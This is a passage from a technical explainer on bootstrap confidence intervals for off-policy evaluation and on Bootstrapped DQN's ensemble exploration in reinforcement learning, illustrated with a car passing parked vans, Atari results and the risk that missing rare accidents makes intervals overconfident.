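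Running a large regression 100 times takes a lot of compute, so Hao and colleagues also tested a version that needs less. It picks a random subset of about $\sqrt K$ episodes, draws $K$ episodes from that subset with replacement, and compares the draw's estimate with the subset's. This did nearly as well in their tests, and they regard subsets larger than $\sqrt K$ as relatively safe. The method looks riskier when the estimate depends on rare events. For the log of 10,000 passes by a parked van, each subset would have 100 passes, and about nine subsets in ten would contain none of the ten braking events that matter most.

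### Why episodes must stay whole

The bootstrap imitates the way the data arose, so the items it draws should be independent. Episodes usually are independent, but transitions within an episode are not, because each one starts in the state where the previous one ended. In the example, each of the eight drives passes each van once. An analyst who drew 16 single passes might get 11 of the first van and 5 of the second, which no set of eight drives could produce.

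The problem can be worse when the recorded state is incomplete. Suppose children are near both vans on school days and the log omits the date. A drive past both vans then provides little more evidence than a drive past one. If conditions at the two vans always matched and every driver held speed, resampling single passes would make the interval about 30% too narrow.

Hao and colleagues compared the two ways of resampling in Cliff Walking, a small grid world where a walker must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. They added random slips to the moves and set the penalty for a fall at −50. They could simulate as many logs as they liked, so they knew the estimate's true variability. They repeated the test in Taxi, another standard grid world, and used millions of episodes, so a shortage of data cannot explain the differences.

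| Task | Correct 90% interval | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | −20.44 to −19.74 | −20.40 to −19.74 | −20.52 to −19.58 |
| Taxi | 2.49 to 3.82 | 2.45 to 3.73 | 2.01 to 4.09 |

Resampling transitions made the interval about a third too wide in Cliff Walking and more than 50% too wide in Taxi. (The paper also gives a true variance of 0.45 for Cliff Walking, ten times what the interval's width implies, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) Kostrikov and Nachum do resample single transitions, because their theory assumes that each transition was recorded independently, which is not true of logs of drives or hospital stays.

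### What the theory guarantees

Hao and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works under the same conditions that make linear fitted Q-evaluation consistent, namely data support and Bellman completeness. For a given log, the resampled errors approach the same normal distribution as the real error:

$$\sqrt N(\hat v - v) \to \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sqrt N(\hat v^* - \hat v) \to \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

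Here $v$ is the true value and $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. In the limit as $N \to \infty$, a 90% interval therefore contains $v$ 90% of the time.

Their formula for σ² also shows how data support affects the width of the interval. For a table of Q-values with separate entries for each time step, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat v) \approx \frac1K \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\mu_h^\pi(s,a)}{\bar\mu_h(s,a)}\right)^2 \varepsilon_h^2\right]$$

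where $\mu_h^\pi$ and $\bar\mu_h$ are the probabilities of a state and action at step $h$ under the target and behaviour policies, and $\varepsilon_h$ is the random part of the temporal-difference target. The support ratio enters squared. At the single-van crossing it is 100 for hard braking, which occurs once per thousand passes in the log, and the discounted outcome of braking has a variance of 729. The braking term is therefore 0.001 × 100² × 729 / 10,000 = 0.73, and its square root is the standard error of 0.85 found earlier.

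*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends these results from linear functions to smooth nonlinear ones. It also justifies a variant of the bootstrap that gives every episode a random positive weight instead of drawing some episodes twice and others not at all. The results still require completeness and a unique best setting of the parameters. An ordinary neural network has no unique best setting, because swapping two hidden units leaves its output unchanged. The paper contains no experiments, and its finite-sample error bound includes a constant that Zhang and colleagues could not work out in general. The results make bootstrapping a neural network more plausible but don't guarantee any particular interval.

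Kostrikov and Nachum's guarantee for tables requires a minimum probability for every reachable state and action because their proof treats the estimate as a smooth function of the distribution of the recorded data. The bootstrap is valid if a slight change in that distribution always changes the estimate slightly and almost linearly, a property called Hadamard differentiability. A state-action pair with almost no probability violates this condition because the estimate depends on the analyst's prior assumption until the pair is recorded once, and then depends entirely on that record. If a log contained a single fast pass, about 37% of resamples would leave it out, and in those resamples the value of holding speed would revert to the analyst's assumption.

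Limiting the support ratio does not guarantee a smooth estimate. Kostrikov and Nachum construct a problem in which a starting state leads to infinitely many others with smaller and smaller probabilities. There is only one possible action, so the data come from the target policy itself and the ratio is 1 everywhere. The estimate is still not smooth, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove one of the rarer states. Their proof therefore fails for this problem, but the intervals may still be correct, since nobody knows in general which conditions the bootstrap strictly needs. In a finite table, the proof's condition holds as long as every probability is nonzero, but with continuous states or actions, such as speeds and drug doses, it almost never holds.

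One remedy is to smooth the jump by always mixing some of the prior assumption into the estimated probabilities:

$$\hat T^\kappa(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{\hat d(s,a,s') + \kappa\, T_{\text{prior}}(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat d(s,a)+\kappa}$$

where $\hat d$ is the frequency in the log and κ is a fixed positive number. Rewards get the same treatment. The bootstrap is then valid whatever the data support, but the interval is for the smoothed value and not the true one. Suppose that the prior assumption at the crossing is that braking always succeeds, and that κ is 0.001, the same as the frequency of braking in the log. The estimated collision rate is then half the true rate. As data accumulate, the interval for holding speed closes in on 7.65, while the true value is 7.2.

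All these results apply to a target policy chosen in advance. According to the survey, intervals are particularly difficult to construct when the same data are used to choose the best policy as the target and several policies may be equally good. At the crossing, holding speed beats slowing down by only 0.1, and slowing down has the higher value in about a quarter of resamples. The estimated value of the best policy is then the larger of two uncertain numbers, so it tends to be too high and does not follow a normal distribution.

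### Intervals in simulated tasks

The guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data, so simulations are needed to find out how much data is enough. In Cliff Walking, the coverage of the 90% intervals from Hao and colleagues' bootstrap method approached 90% as the number of episodes grew, and the intervals were almost as narrow as the ideal interval calculated from the true error distribution. With ten episodes, they contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Hao and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for logs of more than 50 episodes.

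Kostrikov and Nachum found a similar threshold in Frozen Lake, where a walker crosses slippery ice to a goal. The behaviour policy was the target policy with 20% random actions, which reduced its value from about 0.0007 to 0.0002 on the scale of a single reward. Over 200 simulated datasets, the intervals' coverage was far below the intended level with fewer than 50 episodes. A small log usually varies less than the population it came from, and resampling cannot restore the missing variation. With a single observation, every resample is identical and the interval is a single point.

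Their remedy is to add noise to the rewards. Each transition goes into the dataset three times: once unchanged, once with a fixed amount added to its reward and once with the same amount subtracted. Setting that amount to 0.25 standard deviations of the recorded rewards brought coverage close to the intended level, usually slightly above it, even for small logs. This setting is a practical choice. The amount their theory shows to be sufficient would be about 1,200 times the largest possible reward in Frozen Lake, and the resulting interval would be useless.

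With neural networks, regularisation mattered more than noise. Kostrikov and Nachum tested three simulated robots (an arm, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper), some with as few as ten recorded episodes. For smoothing, they used weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. Without it, the 95% intervals from fitted Q-evaluation sometimes lay entirely outside the plotted range, and those from a learned model diverged. Adding weight decay made fitted Q-evaluation much more stable, but some model-based intervals for the runner were biased enough to miss the true value. Each setting had only five runs, too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 80%. Kostrikov and Nachum also tried plain ensembles without resampling and got poor intervals, a problem discussed in a later section.

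Hao and colleagues also tried neural networks in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the policy chooses among antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 for a discharge and −1 for a life-critical state. They evaluated two policies from the same 100, 300 or 500 episodes and plotted one joint confidence region for each number of episodes, with the true values marked. They considered the results reliable but did not report a coverage rate, which cannot be estimated from one region per number of episodes.

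The correlation between the two estimates may be the more useful result of that experiment. Using the same resamples for both policies shows whether the errors in their estimates are correlated, and the correlation was stronger when the policies were more alike. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and the correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of only 0.045. Two intervals can therefore be wide and overlap even when the difference between the policies is clear.

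### Accidents that are missing from the log

Suppose a policy causes an accident on 1% of trips. A safe trip earns 1 point and an accident loses 100, so the policy's true value is about zero. The log contains 50 trips made under this same policy, so data support is not a problem. There is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the log contains no accidents. In that case, no resample contains one either, so every resampled estimate is exactly 1 and the 90% interval runs from 1 to 1.

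When the log does contain an accident, the interval nearly always includes the true value, so the overall coverage of the "90%" interval is about 40%. When it contains none, reward noise does not help, because the standard deviation of 50 identical rewards is zero. Randomly weighting the episodes does not help either, and more resamples only repeat the same number. An analyst who saw only the interval would take it for a very precise result.

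The advice to use more than 50 episodes comes from tasks in which important events happen often. Here, it takes 299 trips to have a 95% chance of recording even one accident. When the data come from a different policy, the total number of episodes is even less informative. The crossing log has 10,000 passes but only ten braking events. If one in ten such events ends in a collision, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten did, and the bootstrap would then show no uncertainty about how often braking fails.

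A simple calculation gives a far more informative lower bound than the interval from 1 to 1. If the true accident rate were 5.8%, a log of 50 trips would be free of accidents only 5% of the time. An accident-free log of that length therefore rules out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, which puts the value at about −4.9 or higher. This bound depends on the analyst's knowledge that accidents are possible and carry a 100-point penalty, which is not in the log.

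### Bounds that hold for any sample size

Concentration inequalities build in that knowledge by requiring a limit on how large or small an observation can be. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. For $n$ independent observations that lie in a range of width $b$, the true mean $v$ satisfies

$$v \ \ge\ \bar x - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\bar x$ is the observed mean. The statement holds for every $n$ and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the 50 accident-free trips the range is 101, and the 95% lower bound is −16.5. That is looser than −4.9, but it contains the truth, because the range includes accidents whether or not one has happened.

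In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh computed confidence bounds on a policy's value using data from other policies. Importance sampling turns each recorded episode into an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value, and a concentration inequality then bounds the mean of these estimates. The same argument does not work for fitted Q-evaluation, because its estimates are biased and it produces one number for the whole log instead of one per episode.

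Importance weights widen the range, which increases the number of drives needed. In the two-van example, the weights go up to 4 and the returns up to 10, so $b$ is 40, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 2,400 drives for a margin of 1 point. With ten vans, the weights go up to 1,024 and the returns up to 50, and the same margin takes nearly four billion drives. Thomas and colleagues used an inequality designed for importance-weighted returns, which gives narrower intervals because it accounts for how rarely the largest values occur. In Hao and colleagues' Cliff Walking tests, its intervals were still much wider than the bootstrap's, including when the data came from the target policy.

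Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because they fail approximately 5% of the time if the log is representative, whereas bounds from concentration inequalities fail at most 5% of the time. They recommend concentration inequalities when safety requires a strict guarantee and enough data are available. For rare accidents, though, the guarantee holds only if the stated worst case is correct. It also requires the behaviour policy's true action probabilities, as importance sampling itself does.

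### Bootstrapping a learned model

Hanna and colleagues looked for tighter bounds from small logs. Their first method resamples whole episodes, fits a model of the environment to each resample and simulates the target policy in that model. Their second bootstraps the weighted doubly robust estimator, using a single model fitted to the full log. They tested 95% lower bounds on two simulated tasks, Mountain Car and a continuous version of a cliff world. Both methods' bounds generally approached the true value with less data than those from bootstrapped importance sampling, and their error rates were close to or below the intended 5%. With only two recorded episodes, the error rates of all the methods could exceed 5%.

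A wrong model is a more serious problem than a small log, because more data do not correct it. In the cliff world the true dynamics were linear, and the researchers deliberately fitted a model with squares and cubes of each state variable but without the variable itself. The bound from this model settled well below the true value. That error was on the safe side, but another wrong model could just as easily have produced a bound that was too high. Resampling measures how much the fitted model varies from one log to another, so it can miss an error that is the same every time.

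The doubly robust version avoids this error in large samples, but in small ones its estimate is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. If the behaviour policy is better than the target policy, the lower bound for the target policy comes out too high. Hanna and colleagues point out that this does no harm when the user only needs to know whether the target policy beats the behaviour policy, since the bound will still be below the behaviour policy's value. They recommend the model-based version when the target policy is deterministic or the behaviour policy is unknown. Both conditions are common in medicine, but an accurate model is also hard to build there.

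*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for problems small enough for a table. When the data came from a policy other than the one being evaluated, its model-based intervals were much shorter than those from resampling the log. However, they could under-cover when the sample was small and the two policies were very different, which is when an analyst would most want a short interval.

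### Adding synthetic episodes

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, use a generative model to add synthetic episodes to the log. One of their two methods gives conformal intervals, which a later section explains, for the value from a particular starting state. The other, DR-PPI, estimates the average value over all starting states. It fits a generative model to half of the log, simulates the target policy in it, and uses the other half to correct the result:

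$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} J(\tilde\tau_i) + \frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\Big(\rho_j J(\tau_j) - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M J(\tilde\tau_{m,j})\Big)$$

$J$ is the return of an episode, $\tau_j$ is one of the $n/2$ recorded episodes in the second half, and $\rho_j$ is its importance weight. The $N_f$ episodes $\tilde\tau_i$ and the $M$ episodes $\tilde\tau_{m,j}$ are synthetic, and the latter begin in the same state as $\tau_j$. The two halves swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the two results. A model that overestimates every return by 10 points adds 10 to the first term and subtracts 10 from the second, so its bias cancels. The interval comes from a normal approximation, and its coverage is correct in the limit even if the model is wrong.

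The correction still contains the importance weights, so most of their variance remains. The table compares 95% intervals in three simulated tasks and in a set of hospital patients who received potassium. Coverage is calculated over 50 repetitions, or 25 for the robot.

| Task | True value | Width, bootstrapped importance sampling | Width, DR-PPI | Coverage, DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.51 | 1,982 | 1,918 | 96% |
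| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 96% |
| Simulated running robot | 1,975.75 | 272 | 282 | 96% |
| Potassium treatment | 0.746 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 98% |

The synthetic data made the sepsis interval about 20% narrower and the inventory interval 3% narrower, but did not help in the other two tasks. Even the narrowed sepsis interval covers more than half of the range between certain death and certain discharge.

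The alternatives with narrow intervals were worse. Adding synthetic episodes to the log as if they were real, then using importance sampling, gave intervals that missed the true value in all four tasks. In the sepsis simulator, these intervals were less than 0.01 wide. Intervals from a bootstrapped Q-function, tested on the value from a single starting state, missed in three of the four tasks. Correct 95% intervals would miss that often in only about one in 2,000 sets of four tests, which is strong evidence against that implementation. The tests do not show how much of the error came from the Q-function and how much from the resampling.

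Mandyam and colleagues limit the largest importance weights in DR-PPI to keep the intervals from becoming enormous, but their theory leaves out the resulting bias. The method also depends on accurate probabilities for the behaviour policy. In the inventory task, the true policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.09. When the researchers shifted most of these probabilities by 0.02, coverage fell from 96% to 82%. Estimates of doctors' treatment probabilities could easily be off by that much. A log without accidents is also still a problem, because a model fitted to it will probably generate no accidents and the correction has none to add.

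Mandyam and colleagues suggest calculating both the bootstrapped importance sampling interval and the DR-PPI interval and using the narrower one, because both methods covered the true value in their tests. They leave a more rigorous rule to future work. Their current rule is risky for safety decisions. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the narrower one can miss it up to 10% of the time. An interval is often narrow because the log happens to lack the large weights or accidents that would have widened it, and the rule tends to select those intervals.

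## Bootstrapped DQN: training many value estimates at once

Bootstrap intervals are computed from a finished log for a policy chosen in advance. A learner that is still collecting data needs a faster method, because rerunning a hundred regressions after every episode would take too long. Bootstrapped DQN trains several Q-functions side by side as the data arrive. Osband and colleagues designed it for exploration, and later researchers who adapted it for caution kept some design choices that suit exploration better.

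### Acting on a random draw

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. The learner starts with a probability distribution over each option's value (the prior) and updates it into a posterior as data arrive. Before each choice, it draws one value per option from the posterior and takes the option with the highest draw.

At the crossing, holding speed has an estimated value of 7.2 with a standard error of 0.85, and slowing down has an estimated value of 7.1 with almost no error. If the error is normally distributed, a draw for holding speed would exceed 7.1 on about 55% of passes, and the car would hold its speed on those passes. If the estimate for holding speed were only 6.5, the car would still hold its speed on about 24% of passes. The method stops choosing an option only when the data make it very unlikely to be the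 best.

*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), an extension to sequences of decisions that Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000. At the start of each episode, PSRL draws a complete Markov decision process from the posterior, including every transition probability and average reward. It computes the best policy for that process and follows it until the episode ends.

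The standard measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. Given the data so far, the true process $M$ and the drawn process $M_k$ have the same probability distribution, so their best achievable values are equal on average. The expected regret of the policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ is therefore

$$\mathbb E\left[V^{*}_{M} - V^{\pi_k}_{M}\right] = \mathbb E\left[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}_{M}\right]$$

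where $V^*_M$ is the value of the best policy in $M$, and $V^{\pi_k}_M$ is the value of $\pi_k$ there. The right-hand side is the difference between what the learner expects from its policy and what the policy really earns. Following the policy produces exactly the data that shrink this difference.

The bound from 2013 was larger than the best possible one by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$, which is about 45 for a problem with $S = 100$ states and $H = 20$ steps. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unmodified PSRL has a total regret over $K$ episodes with $A$ actions of order

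$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with $K$. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this rate when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. The proof covers every prior, including those in which evidence about one state changes beliefs about another.

The bound assumes exact draws from the posterior and exact planning, and a neural network provides neither. Goo and Hong leave approximate versions to future work. The bound is also an average over processes drawn from the learner's prior, so it gives little assurance on a road where collisions are much more common than the prior implies.

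### Drawing a value function

Computing the best policy for a drawn process is impractical when the states are camera images. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) tested and analysed randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which draws a Q-function directly instead. RLSVI works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it fits a linear regression to the temporal-difference targets, draws coefficients from the resulting normal distribution, and uses the drawn function to compute the targets for the step before.

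*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* shows that an ordinary regression on altered data produces the same kind of draw:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac1v\sum_n\left(y_n+z_n-x_n\theta\right)^2+\frac1\lambda\left\|\hat\theta-\theta\right\|^2$$

Here $x_n$ are the features of a recorded state and action, $y_n$ is the target, and $z_n$ is random noise with variance $v$. The vector $\hat\theta$ is a random draw from a prior with variance $\lambda$. Each new set of noise gives a new plausible Q-function without requiring an explicit formula for the posterior.

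The noise averages out where data are plentiful. The outcomes of hard braking at the crossing have a standard deviation of 30. Adding noise of that size to each of the ten recorded outcomes changes their average by about 30/√10 = 9.5 points, which changes the value of holding speed by 0.9 × 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.85, the standard error found earlier. Each transition must keep the same noise throughout the backward calculation. If the noise were redrawn at every step, high and low values would partly cancel before they reached the start of the episode, and the draw would seldom be optimistic enough to justify a long detour.

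The bootstrap can replace the added noise. It needs no noise setting, and its variation adapts to the state. RLSVI would also add noise of size 30 to each of the 100 fast passes by the van, even though the immediate reward there is always 0. That noise alone would move the value of holding speed by 30/√100 = 3 points, while resampling the constant reward would add no variation.

Exploration tolerates this kind of exaggeration. The 2014 proof by Osband and colleagues requires the drawn values to be "stochastically optimistic", which means that

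$$\mathbb E[u(\tilde Q)] \ge \mathbb E[u(Q^*)]$$

for every increasing convex function $u$, given the data. A distribution that is much too wide can satisfy this condition, at the cost of slower learning, whereas one that is too narrow can stop exploration altogether. For bootstrapped DQN, Osband and colleagues likewise want the estimates to be at least as spread out as the correct posterior. A method can meet that requirement and still greatly overstate its uncertainty, so success at exploration is weak evidence of calibration.

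### The algorithm, line by line

Bootstrapped DQN replaces RLSVI's linear regression with a neural network. For Atari games, the first layers process the screen images and are common to all the estimators. The network then splits into $K$ branches called heads, each with a layer of 512 units and one output per action. Head $k$ is a complete Q-function, $Q_k$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, pick a head $k$ at random, with equal probabilities.
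2. At every step, take the action with the highest $Q_k$. Keep the same head until the episode ends.
3. Store each transition in a common replay memory, together with a mask of $K$ zeros and ones. Each entry is 1 with probability $p$, and entry $j$ determines whether head $j$ may learn from the transition.
4. At regular intervals, sample a batch of stored transitions. For each transition, compute a separate target for every head $j$ from that head's own target network:

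$$y^j = r+\gamma\, Q_j\Big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q_j(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\Big)$$

5. Change the weights θ in proportion to $m^j\,\big(y^j-Q_j(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q_j(s,a;\theta)$, where $m^j$ is the mask entry. A zero cancels the update for that head.
6. After a fixed number of steps (10,000 in the Atari runs), copy θ into the target weights $\theta^-$.

The target in step 4 comes from double DQN, in which the current network chooses the next action and the target network evaluates it. This reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of several noisy values. Because each head has its own target, its value estimates for earlier states depend on its own estimates of later rewards.

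The mask approximates resampling with less computation. With $p = 0.5$, each head learns from about half of the data. Drawing each entry from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 comes closer to Efron's procedure, because a transition can count twice or more. The published pseudocode draws a mask at every step, but the experiments used one mask per episode, so each head learns from either all of an episode or none of it.

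Suppose ten heads, each a simple table, train on the crossing log with $p = 0.5$. About five never train on the recorded collision and estimate the value of holding speed at 8.1. The others train on the collision but on only about half of the remaining braking events, so their estimates average 6.3. The standard deviation across heads is about 1.0, close to the standard error of 0.85.

Theory suggests that ten heads may be too few. The results are for linear bandits, which are one-step choices whose average payoff is a linear function of $d$ features. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) proves that about $d\log n$ estimators are enough to match Thompson sampling's regret rate over $n$ rounds. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) lowers this to about $d\log d + d\log\log n$ and gives a minimum of order $d$. If the 512 units in each head counted as features,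 the minimum would be in the hundreds.

These are worst-case results for a simpler problem, and in the Atari game Breakout a few heads gave most of the benefit. A small ensemble is a bigger problem for safety, because ten heads that differ only by chance will often all miss a danger that one plausible model in a hundred would predict.

### Deep exploration

Osband and colleagues tested the algorithm on a row of $N$ states. The learner starts in the second state from the left and moves left or right for $N+9$ steps. The left end gives a small reward, the right end gives a much larger one, and the states in between give none. The best policy is to go right at every step, but until the learner reaches the right end, all its evidence favours going left.

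Random actions rarely get it there. With $N = 20$, the right end is 18 steps away, and a coin flip at every step picks "right" 18 times in a row once in 262,144 episodes. An episode has some steps to spare, so a few wrong turns are affordable. Osband and colleagues give what they call a conservative lower bound on the expected number of episodes for any shallow method, meaning one that doesn't plan several steps ahead to gain information:

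$$99+2^{N-11}$$

The task counted as learned after 100 episodes with the best possible reward, which is why the bound includes 99. The bound is 611 episodes for a chain of 20 states and about 524,000 for 30. In runs of 2,000 episodes, Bootstrapped DQN's learning time rose only gradually with the length of the chain.

Bootstrapped DQN succeeds because it needs only one optimistic head. Suppose the learner has reached state 10 but has never gone right from there. If one head happens to value going right above going left, updates through its target network pass that high value back, one state at a time, until the head prefers going right from the start. The next time the algorithm picks this head, the learner goes straight to state 10 and tries the new action. No head has to begin with the right policy for the whole chain, which would be exponentially unlikely.

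This kind of exploration is "deep" because the learner accepts several uninformative steps to learn something at the end of them. It depends on keeping one head for the whole episode. Suppose five of the ten heads favour going right everywhere and the other five favour going left. Following one head takes the learner to the right end in half of all episodes. Picking a new head at every step makes each move a coin flip again, and the chance of taking a direct route there falls back to one in 262,144.

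Following the majority vote fails for a different reason. If three heads favour right and seven favour left, the learner goes left every time and never collects the data that could change the result. Osband and colleagues tested both alternatives with the same network, and neither explored deeply.

Bootstrapped DQN also did about as well as PSRL on a chain where a move to the right failed half the time, although only PSRL received a table of the states. Bootstrapped DQN was somewhat sensitive to how the states were encoded. When each state had its own input, two of ten runs failed to find the best policy within 2,000 episodes.

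Keeping one draw for a whole episode isn't enough if the draws are too similar. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) compared several methods on a task of this kind called DeepSea. One method, which confines the randomness to the network's last layer, had regret as high as ordinary DQN's. The paper attributes this to the earlier layers learning nearly identical features for states the learner has never visited. The paper's own method trains a single network on randomly weighted data with some artificial transitions added, and keeps one draw for each episode.

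### The Atari results

In 2016, Osband and colleagues compared bootstrapped DQN with double DQN on 49 Atari games, using ten heads and 200 million frames per game. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster on average but took up to 20% more computing time. Its best scores were no better overall. In the published table, it is ahead in 24 games, behind in 24 and tied in Pong.

Bootstrapped DQN's advantage was in the reward it collected while learning. On a normalised measure of this reward for 14 games, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.35 for the researchers' own DQN. The 0.62 came from a version in which all ten heads trained the shared layers at full strength. A version that divided their combined effect by ten scored 0.41, and generally reached higher final scores but learned more slowly early on. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, bootstrapped DQN reached the first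 key after 20 million frames but failed to learn properly from that success. DQN found no reward in 200 million frames.

Osband and colleagues measured scores with the heads voting, so their results combine the effects of better exploration and voting. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, measured the two effects separately on 55 games, using ten networks with no shared layers. The individual networks did worse than double DQN in most games, though voting often made up for the loss. In most of the games where the vote beat double DQN, the individual networks scored well below the vote, so most of the benefit in those games came from voting.

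The cause appears to be that each network chose the actions in only a tenth of the episodes but learned from all of them. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches of data, with one agent acting in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. The second agent scored much lower, so learning mostly from another policy's data was enough to cause a loss about as large as the ensemble's. Every estimator trained on a hospital dataset learns entirely from other people's decisions, so this problem affects all of them.

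Using fewer networks or more shared layers improved the individual networks but made their votes more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting. Newer methods explore some games better. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in Qbert and Gravitar, bootstrapped DQN stopped improving earlier than the other methods tested.

### When every head sees all the data

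The masking probability $p$ made little difference in the Atari runs, and every value tested did better than DQN. A head that sees a fraction $p$ of the data needs about $1/p$ times as many training steps, so Osband and colleagues chose $p = 1$, which meant that all ten heads learned from the same transitions. They acknowledge that the result is "not actually a traditional bootstrap at all". The best-known experiments therefore used an ordinary ensemble, without the data masking that gives the method its name.

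*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* suggests several reasons why the heads still differed. The heads start from different random weights, and a deep network can fit the same data in many ways that disagree elsewhere. Each head has its own target network, so the same transition can produce different targets. Atari games are deterministic, so one observation of a transition is enough to know its outcome. Finally, DQN learns slowly, and the replay memories might have been nearly identical even with $p = 0.5$.

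Even with separate targets, the heads converge to the same values when the data are complete. In a table that contains every state and action, each round of updates multiplies the largest difference between two heads by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, a difference of 2 points falls below 0.02 within 44 rounds. Any remaining disagreement reflects the starting weights and the length of training. It does not show how much the estimate would change with another dataset, which a confidence interval is supposed to measure.

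In the same paper, however, Osband and colleagues found resampling essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates in a small regression task with 20 noisy data points. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that helps explain the difference. In linear regression, models with different random starting weights all converge to the same answer and show no uncertainty. Resampling adds substantial value when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs, but little when the ratio is uniform and another source of diversity is well tuned.

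Resampling helps in the crossing example, because a clear road always gives 10 and hard braking gives either 0 or −100. Ten tables trained on the full log would all value holding speed at 7.2, so their spread would be zero, while the true standard error is 0.85. The Atari finding is therefore a poor reason to omit resampling in driving or medicine, where the same action can lead to very different outcomes.

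Resampling alone can't represent uncertainty where the log contains no relevant data, because there is nothing to leave out or repeat. In *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, Osband and Van Roy (2015) added artificial data to represent prior uncertainty and called this critical to effective exploration. Bootstrapped DQN relies on random starting weights for the same purpose, but Osband and colleagues warned that this would not work in every situation. The next section covers randomized prior functions, a more deliberate solution.

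### Exploration where mistakes cause harm

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* illustrates the danger with a diver who descends through a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns, moving left or right at each step. A chest in the far corner contains either a treasure worth 1 point or a bomb worth $-1$, with equal probability. Each move towards the chest carries a small penalty. A learner that never explores never reaches the chest, and one that chooses its moves by coin flip takes about $2^N$ episodes, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 rows. A learner that picks a plausible value function at random for each episode and follows it can expect to learn what the chest contains within $2N$ episodes, or 100 for 50 rows.

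The diver finds out what is in the chest by opening it, and half the time it contains a bomb. Deep exploration is efficient because it reaches remote, poorly understood states quickly, so it also reaches remote dangers quickly. The diver loses only 1 point and can start again, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when the real equivalent of the bomb is hitting a pedestrian or giving a fatal dose.

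At the crossing with $p = 0.5$, the heads that value holding speed most highly are those whose masks excluded the collision. These heads would control about half of all drives, and in those drives the car would hold its speed past every parked van until the drive ended. A controller that takes occasional random actions can also cause an accident, but it usually returns to its best estimate at the next step, whereas Bootstrapped DQN follows one head, including its errors, for the whole episode.

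The regret guarantees do not prevent this. Regret is the total reward lost, so ten collisions at 100 points each count the same as 1,000 delays of 1 point. A learner can have the best possible regret rate and still cause many accidents while it learns.

Osband and colleagues also proposed counting the heads' votes for each action as a measure of uncertainty, which they thought could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. In videos of several games, they observed that the heads agreed at important moments and differed at less important ones. But agreement is reassuring only if the heads would have disagreed when the evidence was weak. Ten tables trained on the full crossing log would all choose to hold speed past the van, based on only ten braking events.

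## Keeping the estimates diverse where data are missing

Resampling cannot represent uncertainty about situations that the log does not contain. In those situations, how much the ensemble members disagree depends on how each network extrapolates, and they may all extrapolate in the same way.

The clearest case is a log in which every reward is zero. Suppose a car receives −100 for a collision and 0 for any other trip, and the log contains 100 trips on dry roads without a collision. Every resample consists of 100 zero rewards. A network trained on any resample learns to output zero for dry roads and will probably output zero for icy roads too, because a constant is the easiest function to learn. Ten such networks would all estimate the value of driving on ice as 0, with a standard deviation of 0.

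*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) demonstrates the problem with eleven data points. The inputs run from −1 to 1, and the label is 5 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else. Small networks trained on the full dataset from different starting weights agreed almost everywhere, even far outside the range of the data. Bootstrapping made them disagree to the right of the data, because some resamples lacked the 5, but they still agreed to the left, where the nearby labels are zero in every resample. Bootstrapped DQN relies on random starting weights for prior uncertainty, but here they made almost no difference.

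### Adding a fixed random network

Osband and colleagues add a second network to each ensemble member:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

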